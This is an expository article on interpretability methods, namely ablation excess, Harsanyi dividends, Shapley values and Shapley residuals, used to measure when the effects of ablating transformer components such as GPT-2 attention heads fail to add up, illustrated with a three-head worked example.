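# Shapley Values and Interaction Indices for Network Components: Measuring When Ablation Effects Do Not Add Up

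## What it means for component effects to add up

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, often remove one part of a network and record how much worse it performs. The damage from removing two parts together is often larger or smaller than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Several measures quantify this gap and divide it among the parts. Some are plain differences between experiments. Others, including the well-known Shapley value, come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players earns together. All of these measures depend on a definition of when there is no gap.

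### Components, ablation and the score

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. For each position in the text, it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer in turn adds its output to the stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention step of a layer as x + y, where x is the stream on entry and y is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads, the units that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

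Each layer also contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes its output as a sum too. Each neuron has a fixed vector and an activation, a number that depends on the input. The MLP multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream (layer normalisation) and converts it into logits. Much of this research relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

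A component is a part that an experimenter can remove separately, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. Some definitions differ, however. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, counts anything one can intervene on, down to a single direction in the residual stream. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, require that a component add its own contribution to the residual stream, which the experimenter can set to zero. Heads, neurons and layers meet both definitions.

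Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, called the baseline, while the rest of the network runs as usual. The choice of baseline can change the measured effects considerably. Zero is the simplest baseline, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results and used an average over related prompts instead.

The experimenter also needs a score. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, so the logit for "Mary" can fall a long way without any change in the prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues for measuring damage with a margin between logits because a common shift cancels and the margin reaches zero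 where the preference flips. The score covers only the two names, and Erramilli points out that some third token could outrank both.

### The additivity claim

Write N for the set of all n components and v(S) for the network's score, averaged over prompts, when only the components in S are working and the experimenter has ablated the rest. This v is the value function. Wang and colleagues use the same quantity under the name F(C), the average logit difference with everything outside a chosen set C knocked out. The ablation effect of a set U is the score lost when U goes and everything else stays:

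Δ(U) = v(N) − v(N\U)

An effect can be negative, since removing some components raises the score. For two components i and j, the ablation excess compares the joint removal with the separate ones:

E(i,j) = Δ(i,j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

Effects are additive if, for every set U, Δ(U) equals the sum of Δ(i) over the members of U. A positive excess of Δ(U) over that sum means that removing the components together does more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

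This is a strong claim because it implies that v(S) equals v(∅), the score with everything ablated, plus the sum of Δ(i) over the components in S, so that each component is worth a fixed amount whatever else is working. For the heads of GPT-2 small, 144 single effects and the intact score would then determine all 2^144 possible scores, roughly 2 × 10^43 of them. Nobody can check that many, so researchers test particular sets. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris describe a test that takes little compute, which is to ablate a group of heads together and compare the change with the sum of the changes from ablating each head alone. A mismatch proves that some of the heads interact, but does not identify which. Interactions might also cancel, so a match does not rule them out. The paper also warns that researchers who do not measure interactions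 are in effect assuming they are zero.

Heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, but the effects of removing them need not add up. *Through the Looking Glass* credits each component with its direct contribution to the output. This accounting is linear, so it predicts that removing several components will change the output by exactly the sum of their contributions. Ablation measures the change independently, and the result can differ from that sum because later components take the stream as their input. Removing an early head changes what later heads and neurons compute, and attention, the MLPs and the final rescaling all respond non-linearly to that change. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of changing a set of components together equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every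 subgroup of two or more. The single effects therefore add up to the joint effect only when the interaction terms are zero or cancel out.

In practice, component effects sometimes add up and sometimes don't. *Accordion* (2026) removes second-pass contributions from a language model that runs some of its layers twice. For layers 7 to 9, removing these contributions one layer at a time raised prediction loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of information), while removing all three together raised it by 8.07. Across four sets of adjacent layers, the joint increase was 15–33% of the sum of the separate increases. Across four sets of layers spaced further apart, it was 96–103%, close to additive. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction: ablating a whole group of linked heads did far more damage than the total from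 ablating its parts separately, which the paper calls "the signature of redundancy". *Accordion* interprets its own gap more cautiously, concluding that single-layer effects are not independent contributions and that the gap does not by itself identify a mechanism.

Additivity also depends on how the experimenter divides the network. Erramilli demonstrates this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers whose internal variables have known names. One program detects the symbol A followed by the symbol B. If the list of components includes the "A then B" detector, an additive model predicts the output perfectly. If the list includes the detector's two inputs (previous token is A, current token is B) but not the detector itself, an additive model explains only about half of the variation in the detector. Adding the product of the two inputs makes the fit perfect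 again. Whether effects add up therefore depends on the network, the list of components, the baseline and the score.

### Why researchers test it

Whether effects add up matters in practice partly because researchers routinely rank components by their single effects and then keep, remove or study the top-ranked ones as a group. This makes sense only if single effects help predict group effects.

The other motive is a hypothesis about how networks work. Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in four language models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that are each only roughly right. Given "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the operands, and together the small increases give 158 the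 highest logit. About 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a recognisable rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts to which it applied by an average of 29%, from a baseline of 95%. The researchers attribute the fact that the drop was only partial partly to other rules that still raised the logit of the right answer.

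Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, may work similarly. The best guess in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin, JackS et al., 2024) is that the model tracks the board with many independent decision rules, each covering a small region, though the researchers could not rule out that it also uses a single succinct algorithm.

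Deleting components can test whether a network relies on separate rules or a shared mechanism. If the network sums the boosts from unrelated rules, the effect of deleting two rules should equal the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. If the answer depends on a shared mechanism, deleting a second part of it should have a different effect from deleting that part alone, because the first deletion has already damaged the mechanism. Additive effects would therefore suggest separate rules, and large interactions would suggest a shared mechanism.

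This hypothesis is tentative, partly because the evidence for the rules is mixed. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, use decision trees to find neurons that encode game rules. However, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules, though it tested only one narrow set of rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes a model's answers at a high level as a weighted combination of heuristics, but acknowledges that this description does not uniquely identify the underlying computation.

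Even where the rules are real, their effects need not add up. The Othello researchers found that rules often cancel one another and that some make up for the errors of others, so the effect of deleting one can depend on which others remain. Nikankin and colleagues measured accuracy in their deletion experiments, and an answer stays correct until its summed boosts fall below those of a rival answer. Accuracy losses from separate deletions can therefore fail to add up even when the boosts add exactly.

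### A three-head example

Suppose a network has three heads, where A and B can each write the answer but both need something that C supplies. For a set S of working heads, let v(S) = 1 if S contains C and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. This adds a part that both routes need to a simpler example from Wang and colleagues, in which either of two identical circuits is enough to produce the behaviour. A and B are redundant because, while C is working, losing either one alone has no effect, but losing both reduces v from 1 to 0. There is also serial dependence, because A works on what C supplies, so losing A has no further effect once C is gone. C is a shared bottleneck because both routes to the answer pass through it.

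| Heads working, S | v(S) | Heads ablated, U | Δ(U) | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | C | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | A, C | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | B, C | 1 | 1 |
| none | 0 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

The single effects are Δ(A) = Δ(B) = 0 and Δ(C) = 1, so an experimenter who ablated one head at a time would conclude that only C matters. But removing A and B together destroys the behaviour, so E(A,B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. For the other two pairs, E(A,C) = E(B,C) = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

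The last row shows why additivity has to hold for every set. Removing all three heads has an effect of 1, which equals the sum of the single effects, so a test on the full group would pass even though additivity fails for A and B. MacLeod and colleagues warn about this cancellation. A pair can also have zero excess when one head depends completely on the other, as A does on C. Removing A has no effect while C works, because B does the same job, and no effect after C is removed, because the answer is already lost.

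Real attention heads are rarely perfectly redundant. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce such parts, although redundancy is more likely when one considers only a single task among all those the model learned.

### Two opposite signs

Game theorists measure the same gap from the other side. They ask what i and j achieve together, beyond what each achieves alone, when some set T of other components is also working. This is the discrete derivative:

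v(T∪ij) − v(T∪i) − v(T∪j) + v(T)

An interaction index averages this quantity over the possible sets T. When T contains every component except i and j, the quantity is v(N) − v(N\j) − v(N\i) + v(N\ij). Substituting the definition of Δ into E(i,j) gives the same four terms with their signs reversed, so the ablation excess is minus the discrete derivative taken with all other components working. For A and B in the example, the derivative with C working is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the excess is +1.

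Under the convention used from here on, redundancy gives a positive excess and a negative interaction index. The excess is positive because ablating two redundant heads together does more damage than ablating each alone does in total. The index is negative because the two heads together contribute less to performance than the sum of what each contributes alone.

Published papers use both sign conventions, so readers need to check the formula to interpret a reported "positive interaction." Erramilli's group interaction has the sign of the excess, as does the pairwise term of Gong and colleagues, which they compute for the whole list of logits at once. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) tabulates the excess for a head and an MLP and notes that it equals minus the interaction term in the paper's own theory. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use both signs in one paper. Their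 INT, a discrete derivative that relates a component to the routes around it, is negative under redundancy, while their xINT, which relates two components to each other and equals E(i,j), is positive.

### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on interactions between heads comes from prompts like the Mary-and-John one, where the model has to name the person who receives the drink. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on over 100,000 such prompts and found that it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads supply the same signal by another route, using previous-token heads,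 which copy information about each token to the next position. These three groups contain nine heads in total. Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), attend to the remaining name and copy it towards the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model heavy losses when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers in layers 9 to 11 take over the copying when the regular name movers are missing.

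## Harsanyi dividends: one term for every group of components

The ablation excess describes one pair of components when all the others are working. A full account of a value function requires a term for every group of components. The standard choice is the Harsanyi dividend, which measures what a group achieves beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in a 1963 paper on bargaining among many players, and mathematicians call the same calculation the Möbius transform.

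### Inclusion and exclusion

The dividend of a group T is

m(T) = Σ over S⊆T of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S)

where |T| is the number of components in T. The sum runs over every subset of T, including T itself and the empty set, and the signs alternate with the size of the subset. For groups of up to three components it gives:

- m(A) = v(A) − v(∅)
- m(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)
- m(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

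The alternating signs correct for double counting. The effect that A and B produce only in combination is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), where v(∅) is the network's score with everything ablated. Both v(A) and v(B) include v(∅), so subtracting them removes it twice, and it has to be added back once. With three components, A's own contribution is part of v(ABC), v(AB) and v(AC). Subtracting v(AB) and v(AC) removes that contribution once too often, so v(A) is added back.

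The same rule in another form is that m(T) equals v(T) minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside T, with m(∅) = v(∅). Rearranging gives the main property of dividends, which is that they sum back to the score:

v(S) = Σ over T⊆S of m(T)

We can check this from the formula by considering any proper subset R of S. The score v(R) appears in the dividend of every group T that contains R and lies within S. If we choose one component that is in S but not in R, we can pair the groups T so that each pair differs only in whether it includes that component. Since v(R) has opposite signs in each pair's two dividends, it cancels from the sum. This holds for every such R, so only v(S) is left.

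Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, reach the same result through unanimity games, which have value 1 if every member of a chosen group is present and 0 otherwise. They show that any game with v(∅) = 0 can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the dividends. In one of their examples, a player that adds exactly 1 to any group it joins has a dividend of 1 on its own, and every larger group containing it has a dividend of 0. Effects are additive in the sense of the previous section exactly when all groups of two or more have a dividend of 0.

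A network with n components has 2^n possible scores and 2^n dividends, so the transform converts one to the other without losing or compressing any information. It works for any list of scores, including random numbers. Dividends that add up to the network's output are therefore not evidence about how the network computes it.

### The three-head example from both ends

In the three-head example, no head scores anything alone, and A and B together fail without C. The single dividends and m(AB) are therefore 0. The remaining dividends are:

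- m(AC) = m(BC) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1
- m(ABC) = 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −1

The two positive terms correspond to the two routes to the answer. When all three heads work, both routes are complete but the score is still 1, so the triple term subtracts the double count. A negative triple dividend therefore does not necessarily mean that the three components interfere with each other.

These dividends start from a fully ablated network and describe the effect of restoring components. Replacing v with Δ in the same formula gives terms that start from the intact model and describe the damage from ablating components. Each pair term is then the ablation excess for that pair. The term for C alone is 1, the term for the pair A and B is 1, the triple term is −1, and the rest are 0. The last column of the table uses a third starting point, explained below.

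| Group | Starting from everything ablated | Starting from the intact model | Averaged over all on-off states |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A, B | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C | −1 | −1 | −1 |

From the ablated end, where the third head is off, A and B each interact with C but not with each other. From the intact end, where the third head is on, only A and B interact. The results differ because A and C depend on each other only when B is off, and A and B duplicate each other only when C is on.

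Gevaert and Saeys give the general rule that the discrete derivative of a group, taken with some other set T working, equals the group's own dividend plus the dividends of all larger groups made by adding members of T. For A and B with C working, this is m(AB) + m(ABC) = 0 − 1 = −1, the negative of their excess. For A and C with B working, it is 1 − 1 = 0. A pair's discrete derivative in the intact model therefore includes the dividends of every larger group that contains the pair.

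Both lists are correct, since each reproduces all eight scores, but one can be much longer than the other. If any one of ten heads is enough for a task, the expansion from the ablated end has a dividend of +1 or −1 for all 1,023 non-empty groups, while the expansion from the intact end has a single term, for the loss of all ten. If the task needs all ten heads at once, the lengths are reversed. The claim that a network has only a few interactions is therefore incomplete without the expansion's starting point.

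Ablation experiments mostly start from the intact network, because it still works with one or two heads missing. Measuring the pair dividends of GPT-2 small starting from all heads off would mean running it with two heads on and 142 off, and it is unclear what we could learn about the task from such a network.

### Averages as the starting point

A third option is to start from the average score when each head is independently on or off with equal probability. In the example this average is 3/8, because three of the eight states succeed. The term for a group is then its discrete derivative averaged over the states of the other heads. For A and C the derivative is 1 with B off and 0 with B on, which averages to 1/2. All three pairs now have nonzero terms, negative for the redundant pair and positive for the pairs whose heads depend on each other. Interaction indices, covered in their own section,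 use the same kind of averaging.

A score is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by +1/2 for every member of its group that is on and by −1/2 for every member that is off. The terms are, up to powers of two, the coefficients in a Fourier expansion of v, which expresses a function of on-off switches as a sum of simple products.

Statisticians use a closely related expansion called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Gevaert and Saeys contrast it with the anchored decomposition, which removes a variable by fixing it at a baseline, whereas functional ANOVA averages over the variable's possible values. They prove that every way of splitting a function into one piece per group of variables corresponds to some rule for removing variables.

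Some interactions appear in the expansion whatever starting point is chosen. Gevaert and Saeys define the minimal dependency structure of a function as the smallest collection of groups that can account for it, and prove that it is unique. For the function x₁ + x₂x₃, it consists of the groups {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. In the three-head example, it is the group of all three heads, whose term is −1 in every column of the table. The starting point changes only how the expansion describes the smaller groups.

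MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, average over data instead of over on-off states. They replace a value with the one it takes on another randomly chosen example, a method known as resample ablation. Their decompositions concern the inputs of a function f, but MacLeod and colleagues note that one can treat components as separate inputs too. For two inputs X and Y, they define the generalized covariance:

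K(X,Y) = (average of f when x and y come from the same example) − (average of f when x and y come from separate examples)

If f multiplies its inputs, K is the ordinary covariance. The generalized cumulant product decomposition (GCPD) expresses the average of f as a sum of such terms, one for each way of sorting the inputs into blocks, where inputs in the same block come from the same example. Three inputs can be sorted in five ways: all separate, one pair together and the third separate (three ways), or all together.

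The generalized Wick product decomposition (GWPD) explains the output on one particular example. Its pair term is

ω(x,y) = f(x,y) − avg f(x,Y) − avg f(X,y) + 2 avg_sep f − avg_joint f

where the capital letters mark inputs that come from other examples, and the last two averages draw both inputs from separate examples and from the same example respectively. If every replacement is one fixed baseline, the last two terms combine into a single f(baseline) and ω becomes the pair dividend.

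Both measures depend on how the inputs vary together in the data, so they can disagree with each other and with the dividend. Take f = xy, where x and y are each 1 in half of the examples and 0 in the rest. On the example x = y = 1, with a baseline of zero, the pair dividend is 1 whatever the data look like. If x and y are independent, K is 0 and ω is 1/4. If x and y always match, K is 1/4 and ω is 0. K can therefore be 0 for a function that is not additive, because it detects an interaction only when co-occurrence in the data brings it out. Even when the function depends on a combination of inputs, ω can be 0 because that combination is normal for the data.

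That sensitivity suits one of MacLeod and colleagues' aims, which is to monitor a deployed model for combinations of inputs or components that interact in ways they did not on well-supervised data. For attention heads, they cite the IOI work on name movers and their backups. They interpret Wang and colleagues as having in effect measured something close to K between the two groups and found it to be large. The match is loose because the experiment resampled the inputs of one group and knocked out the other.

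### The claim that few dividends matter

Dividends are far more useful if nearly all of them are close to 0. A research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued in a series of papers that this is usually true in trained networks. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, treated the words of a sentence or the values in a data table as players, masked them with baseline values, and computed a dividend for every group. For classifiers, the score was the log-odds of the correct answer. For most networks, 10 to 100 groups were enough to approximate the output on all the masked versions of an input. A typical group they describe is "take", "it" and "easy", which together push the output towards the meaning "calm down".

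Part of this sparsity comes from the method. The researchers say the sparsity depends on the baseline values as well as the network, and they tuned the baselines within a small range to increase it. They also used a greedy search to discard weak groups.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, extended the measurements to more networks and to images and three-dimensional shapes. They counted a dividend as salient if its size was more than 5% of the largest one for that input, and found about 20 to 80 salient groups per input. Because the cut-off is relative, the count depends on the size of the largest dividend. To shorten the lists, they also allowed "or" terms, which become active when any member of a group is present.

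In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) later tested the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They chose ten words per sentence as players, which makes 1,024 groups. With the same 5% cut-off, the average number of salient groups was 29 for OPT, 51 for LLaMA and 30 for Aquila. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT.

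The same paper offers a proof that dividends have to be sparse under three assumptions:

- No group with more than M members has a non-zero dividend.
- The average score rises, or at least does not fall, as more inputs are left unmasked.
- Masking does not hurt too much. For some constant p, the average score with m′ inputs unmasked is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m unmasked, where m′ is the smaller number and scores are relative to the fully masked input.

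The number of salient groups of a given size then grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs, much more slowly than the number of possible groups. The bound weakens if positive and negative dividends nearly cancel. On the three language models, the bound averaged between 184 and 293 groups, several times the actual counts.

The evidence for the assumptions is mixed. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences satisfied the assumption about rising scores. The others had more salient groups (80 on average for LLaMA, compared with 51), but still a small share of the 1,024 possible groups. The estimates of p were modest, around 0.9 to 1.5. But the comparison with the bound used M = 9, which for ten-word sentences excludes only the group containing all ten words, so it is a weak test of the idea that large groups do not matter.

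Li and Zhang themselves acknowledge the most basic objection, that a dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the right total without corresponding to anything the network has learned. They therefore also tested whether the same groups recur across inputs and across separately trained networks, and whether a group consistently favours the same category. They report that this held for most tasks, except where a network had collapsed into a nearly linear model or had failed to learn general patterns. Recurrence is better evidence than sparsity alone, because the algebra does not guarantee it.

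Ren and colleagues also list cases where dividends are not sparse. One is a task that depends on parity, such as deciding whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s. Another is random noise in the score. A dividend for ten players adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so independent noise in each score makes the standard deviation of the dividend's noise 32 times as large. A third is a long "or" relation, such as recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches, which spreads over many groups. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such a relation as a single concept and removing it before computing the rest.

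None of this establishes sparsity among heads, neurons or layers, because the players in these experiments are input variables and the network that processes the masked input is intact. The argument also does not transfer easily to components. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, in which a network has to cope with partly hidden inputs, and explicitly not to the network's architecture. Language models normally have to cope with hidden words, but not with the loss of half their heads. The three-head example already breaks the third assumption, because its average score is 0 with one head working and 1 with three, and no value of p allows that. The proof therefore does not cover component dividends, though they may still be few. Redundant heads also have the same "or" structure as the blue patches, and redundancy is among the most common findings in ablation studies.

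### Dividends computed from attention patterns

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, used attention heads as players. He examined GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama on 500 maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each head, he recorded which positions received the most attention, then computed the joint entropy of these records for pairs and triples of heads in the same layer. Joint entropy measures how varied the records of several heads are when considered together.

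Bouchaffra computes dividends from these entropies. His pair dividend is the two heads' mutual information, or how much one head's record reveals about the other's, and it cannot be negative. Every triple dividend he computed was negative, at about −5.4 for heads 0, 1 and 2 in the first layer of GPT-2, and he interprets this as higher-order redundancy. His main text sets a group's energy equal to its entropy, but his pair formula requires minus the entropy, as in his appendix. Using the entropy itself would make the pair terms negative and the reported triples positive. His positive pair terms also indicate shared information, whereas with ablation scores, redundancy makes a pair's dividend negative.

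More seriously, the results may reflect the number of examples. With 500 examples, a head's record can have an entropy of at most ln 500, or 6.215, which it reaches when it is different on every example. BERT's pair dividends are almost all 6.215. If every head is at this ceiling, any one head's record identifies the example and so appears to share all its information with every other head's, whether or not the heads have related functions. Every pair dividend is then +6.215 and every triple dividend −6.215. The GPT-2 figure fits this pattern. If two heads are at the ceiling and the third has an entropy of about 5.4, the triple dividend is about −5.4. Head 1 did have a lower entropy, and the pair dividends in that layer started at about 5.4. Distinguishing redundancy from this ceiling effect would require a larger sample or a coarser record of attention.

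Even with ample data, an entropy dividend would describe where heads attend, not the effect of ablating them. Computing it doesn't involve removing any heads or measuring changes in the output. The damage from losing a head depends on what the head writes to the residual stream and how later components use it. Two heads can attend to the same word but copy different information from it, or attend to different words but promote the same answer.

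Bouchaffra also removed the GPT-2 heads that scored lowest in a ranking built from single and pair terms. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.0. When he removed about 12% or fewer, random choices sometimes did better. These results give some support for using the ranking to prune heads, but they do not test the triple dividends, which the ranking leaves out, or compare removing heads together with removing them separately.

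## The Shapley value of a neuron, head or layer

A list of dividends can have thousands of terms, and it does not directly measure how much any one component matters. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, condenses the list into one number per component. This number is the average increase in the network's score from switching that component on, taken over all the orders in which the components could be switched on one at a time.

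### The formula

For a component i in a network with n components, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ over S⊆N\i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S∪i) − v(S)]

The difference v(S∪i) − v(S) is i's marginal contribution to the set S. The factor in front of it is the share of the n! orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. The weighted sum over subsets therefore equals i's average marginal contribution over all orders.

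The three heads in the example can be added in six orders. In each order, exactly one head completes a route to the answer and raises the score from 0 to 1.

| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

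The subset formula gives the same result. Head A makes a difference only when it joins C alone, and that set has weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

The sets S of any given size have a total weight of 1/n. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effect of ablating a head from the intact model therefore has a weight of only 1/144 in the average. Half of the total weight goes to effects measured in networks with at most half of their heads working.

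### Four axioms and an equal split

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list them as follows:

- Efficiency: the values of all the components add up to the total, v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two components have equal values if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them.
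- Linearity: if one score is the sum of two others, a component's value for that score is the sum of its values for the other two.
- Dummy, or null player: a component that never changes the score has a value of 0.

Game theorists normally assume that v(∅) is 0. A fully ablated network can still score above 0 by chance, so the total to divide among the components is the full network's score minus the fully ablated network's score.

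The axioms lead directly to a formula in terms of dividends. In the unanimity game for a group T, components outside T are dummies and get nothing. The members of T are symmetric, so by efficiency each gets 1/|T|. Since the dividends are the weights on these games, linearity gives

φ(i) = Σ over groups T containing i of m(T)/|T|

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. In the example, the dividends are m(AC) = m(BC) = 1 and m(ABC) = −1. A and B each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

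The expansion that starts from the intact model has different terms but gives the same Shapley values. Its terms are 1 for C, 1 for the pair A and B, and −1 for the triple. Splitting each term equally among its components gives 1/2 − 1/3 for A and 1 − 1/3 for C, as before. The results match because removing components one at a time produces the same differences in score as switching them on in the reverse order. Experimenters therefore don't have to choose between the two starting points when they compute Shapley values.

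The equal split works only if the sum includes every dividend. Bouchaffra ranked heads for pruning by adding a head's own dividend to half of each of its pair dividends, which leaves out the dividends of larger groups. In the three-head example, this gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2, twice the score being divided.

### Different networks with the same values

An equal split doesn't record which components formed the group. Suppose a second network is additive: its heads A, B and C contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 regardless of which other heads are working. It has the same Shapley values as the three-head example but responds to ablation quite differently.

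| Measurement | Three-head example | Additive network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of A, B, C | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Single effects of A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Effect of ablating A and B together | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ablation excess of A and B | +1 | 0 |

Shapley values alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether effects add up. Comparing them with single-ablation effects can help, because the two lists are identical in an additive network, so any difference beyond estimation error means that some components interact. But the lists can also match when components interact. Suppose a network of three components scores 0 when at most one is working, 1 when any two are working and 1.5 when all three are. Each component has a Shapley value of 0.5, and ablating it alone also lowers the score by 0.5, but ablating two together lowers the score by 1.5 rather than 1.

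*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) shows the same loss of information for models with three inputs. When the inputs average 0, the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both give Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1 at the point where all inputs equal 1. Shapley values near zero can also mislead. In a model that predicts whether an office is occupied, a light reading of 320 raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known to be 10. These two effects average close to zero, although light mattered in both cases.

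The Shapley residual captures what a player's Shapley value leaves out. To compute it, each on-off state is treated as a corner of a cube with one dimension per player, so that each edge represents switching one player on. For player i, the method looks for a function on the corners that changes by i's marginal contribution along i's edges and stays constant along the others. Such a function exists only if i contributes the same amount in every state, so otherwise the method uses the closest fit by least squares. The fitted function's increase from the corner with every player off to the corner with every player on is i's Shapley value. The differences between the required and fitted changes along all the edges make up i's Shapley residual.

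All the residuals are zero exactly when the game is additive. A group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals, and it helps locate the interactions. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residual of x₁ is zero, while those of x₂ and x₃ are nonzero but sum to zero, so x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

In the three-head example, the procedure gives residuals that are 65% as large as the marginal contributions for heads A and B, and 37% as large for C. In the additive network, the residuals are all zero. The calculation requires the score of every possible set, which Kumar and colleagues say limits it in practice to 20 to 30 players. That is enough for the heads in one or two layers of GPT-2 small, with everything else left on, but far too few for the whole model.

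### Whether the axioms suit explanation

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), the same research group had already questioned whether anyone should use Shapley values to explain models. The paper is about input features, but several of its arguments also apply to components.

An example from the philosopher Peter Lipton has the same structure as the three-head network. A beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, which was necessary, rather than by either mutation, which was not. Shapley values give the temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6. Removing one factor at a time gives the temperature 1 and each mutation 0, which is closer to how people explain things. But an engineer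 who relied on the same zeros for heads A and B might delete both and break the network. Shapley values at least indicate that A and B matter in some states, which is probably the best practical argument for using them.

Linearity is the most disputed axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls it "mathematically convenient", since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. But they concede that without linearity, a rule could satisfy the other axioms and still give every feature that matters an equal share, even in a linear model where some features matter far more than others.

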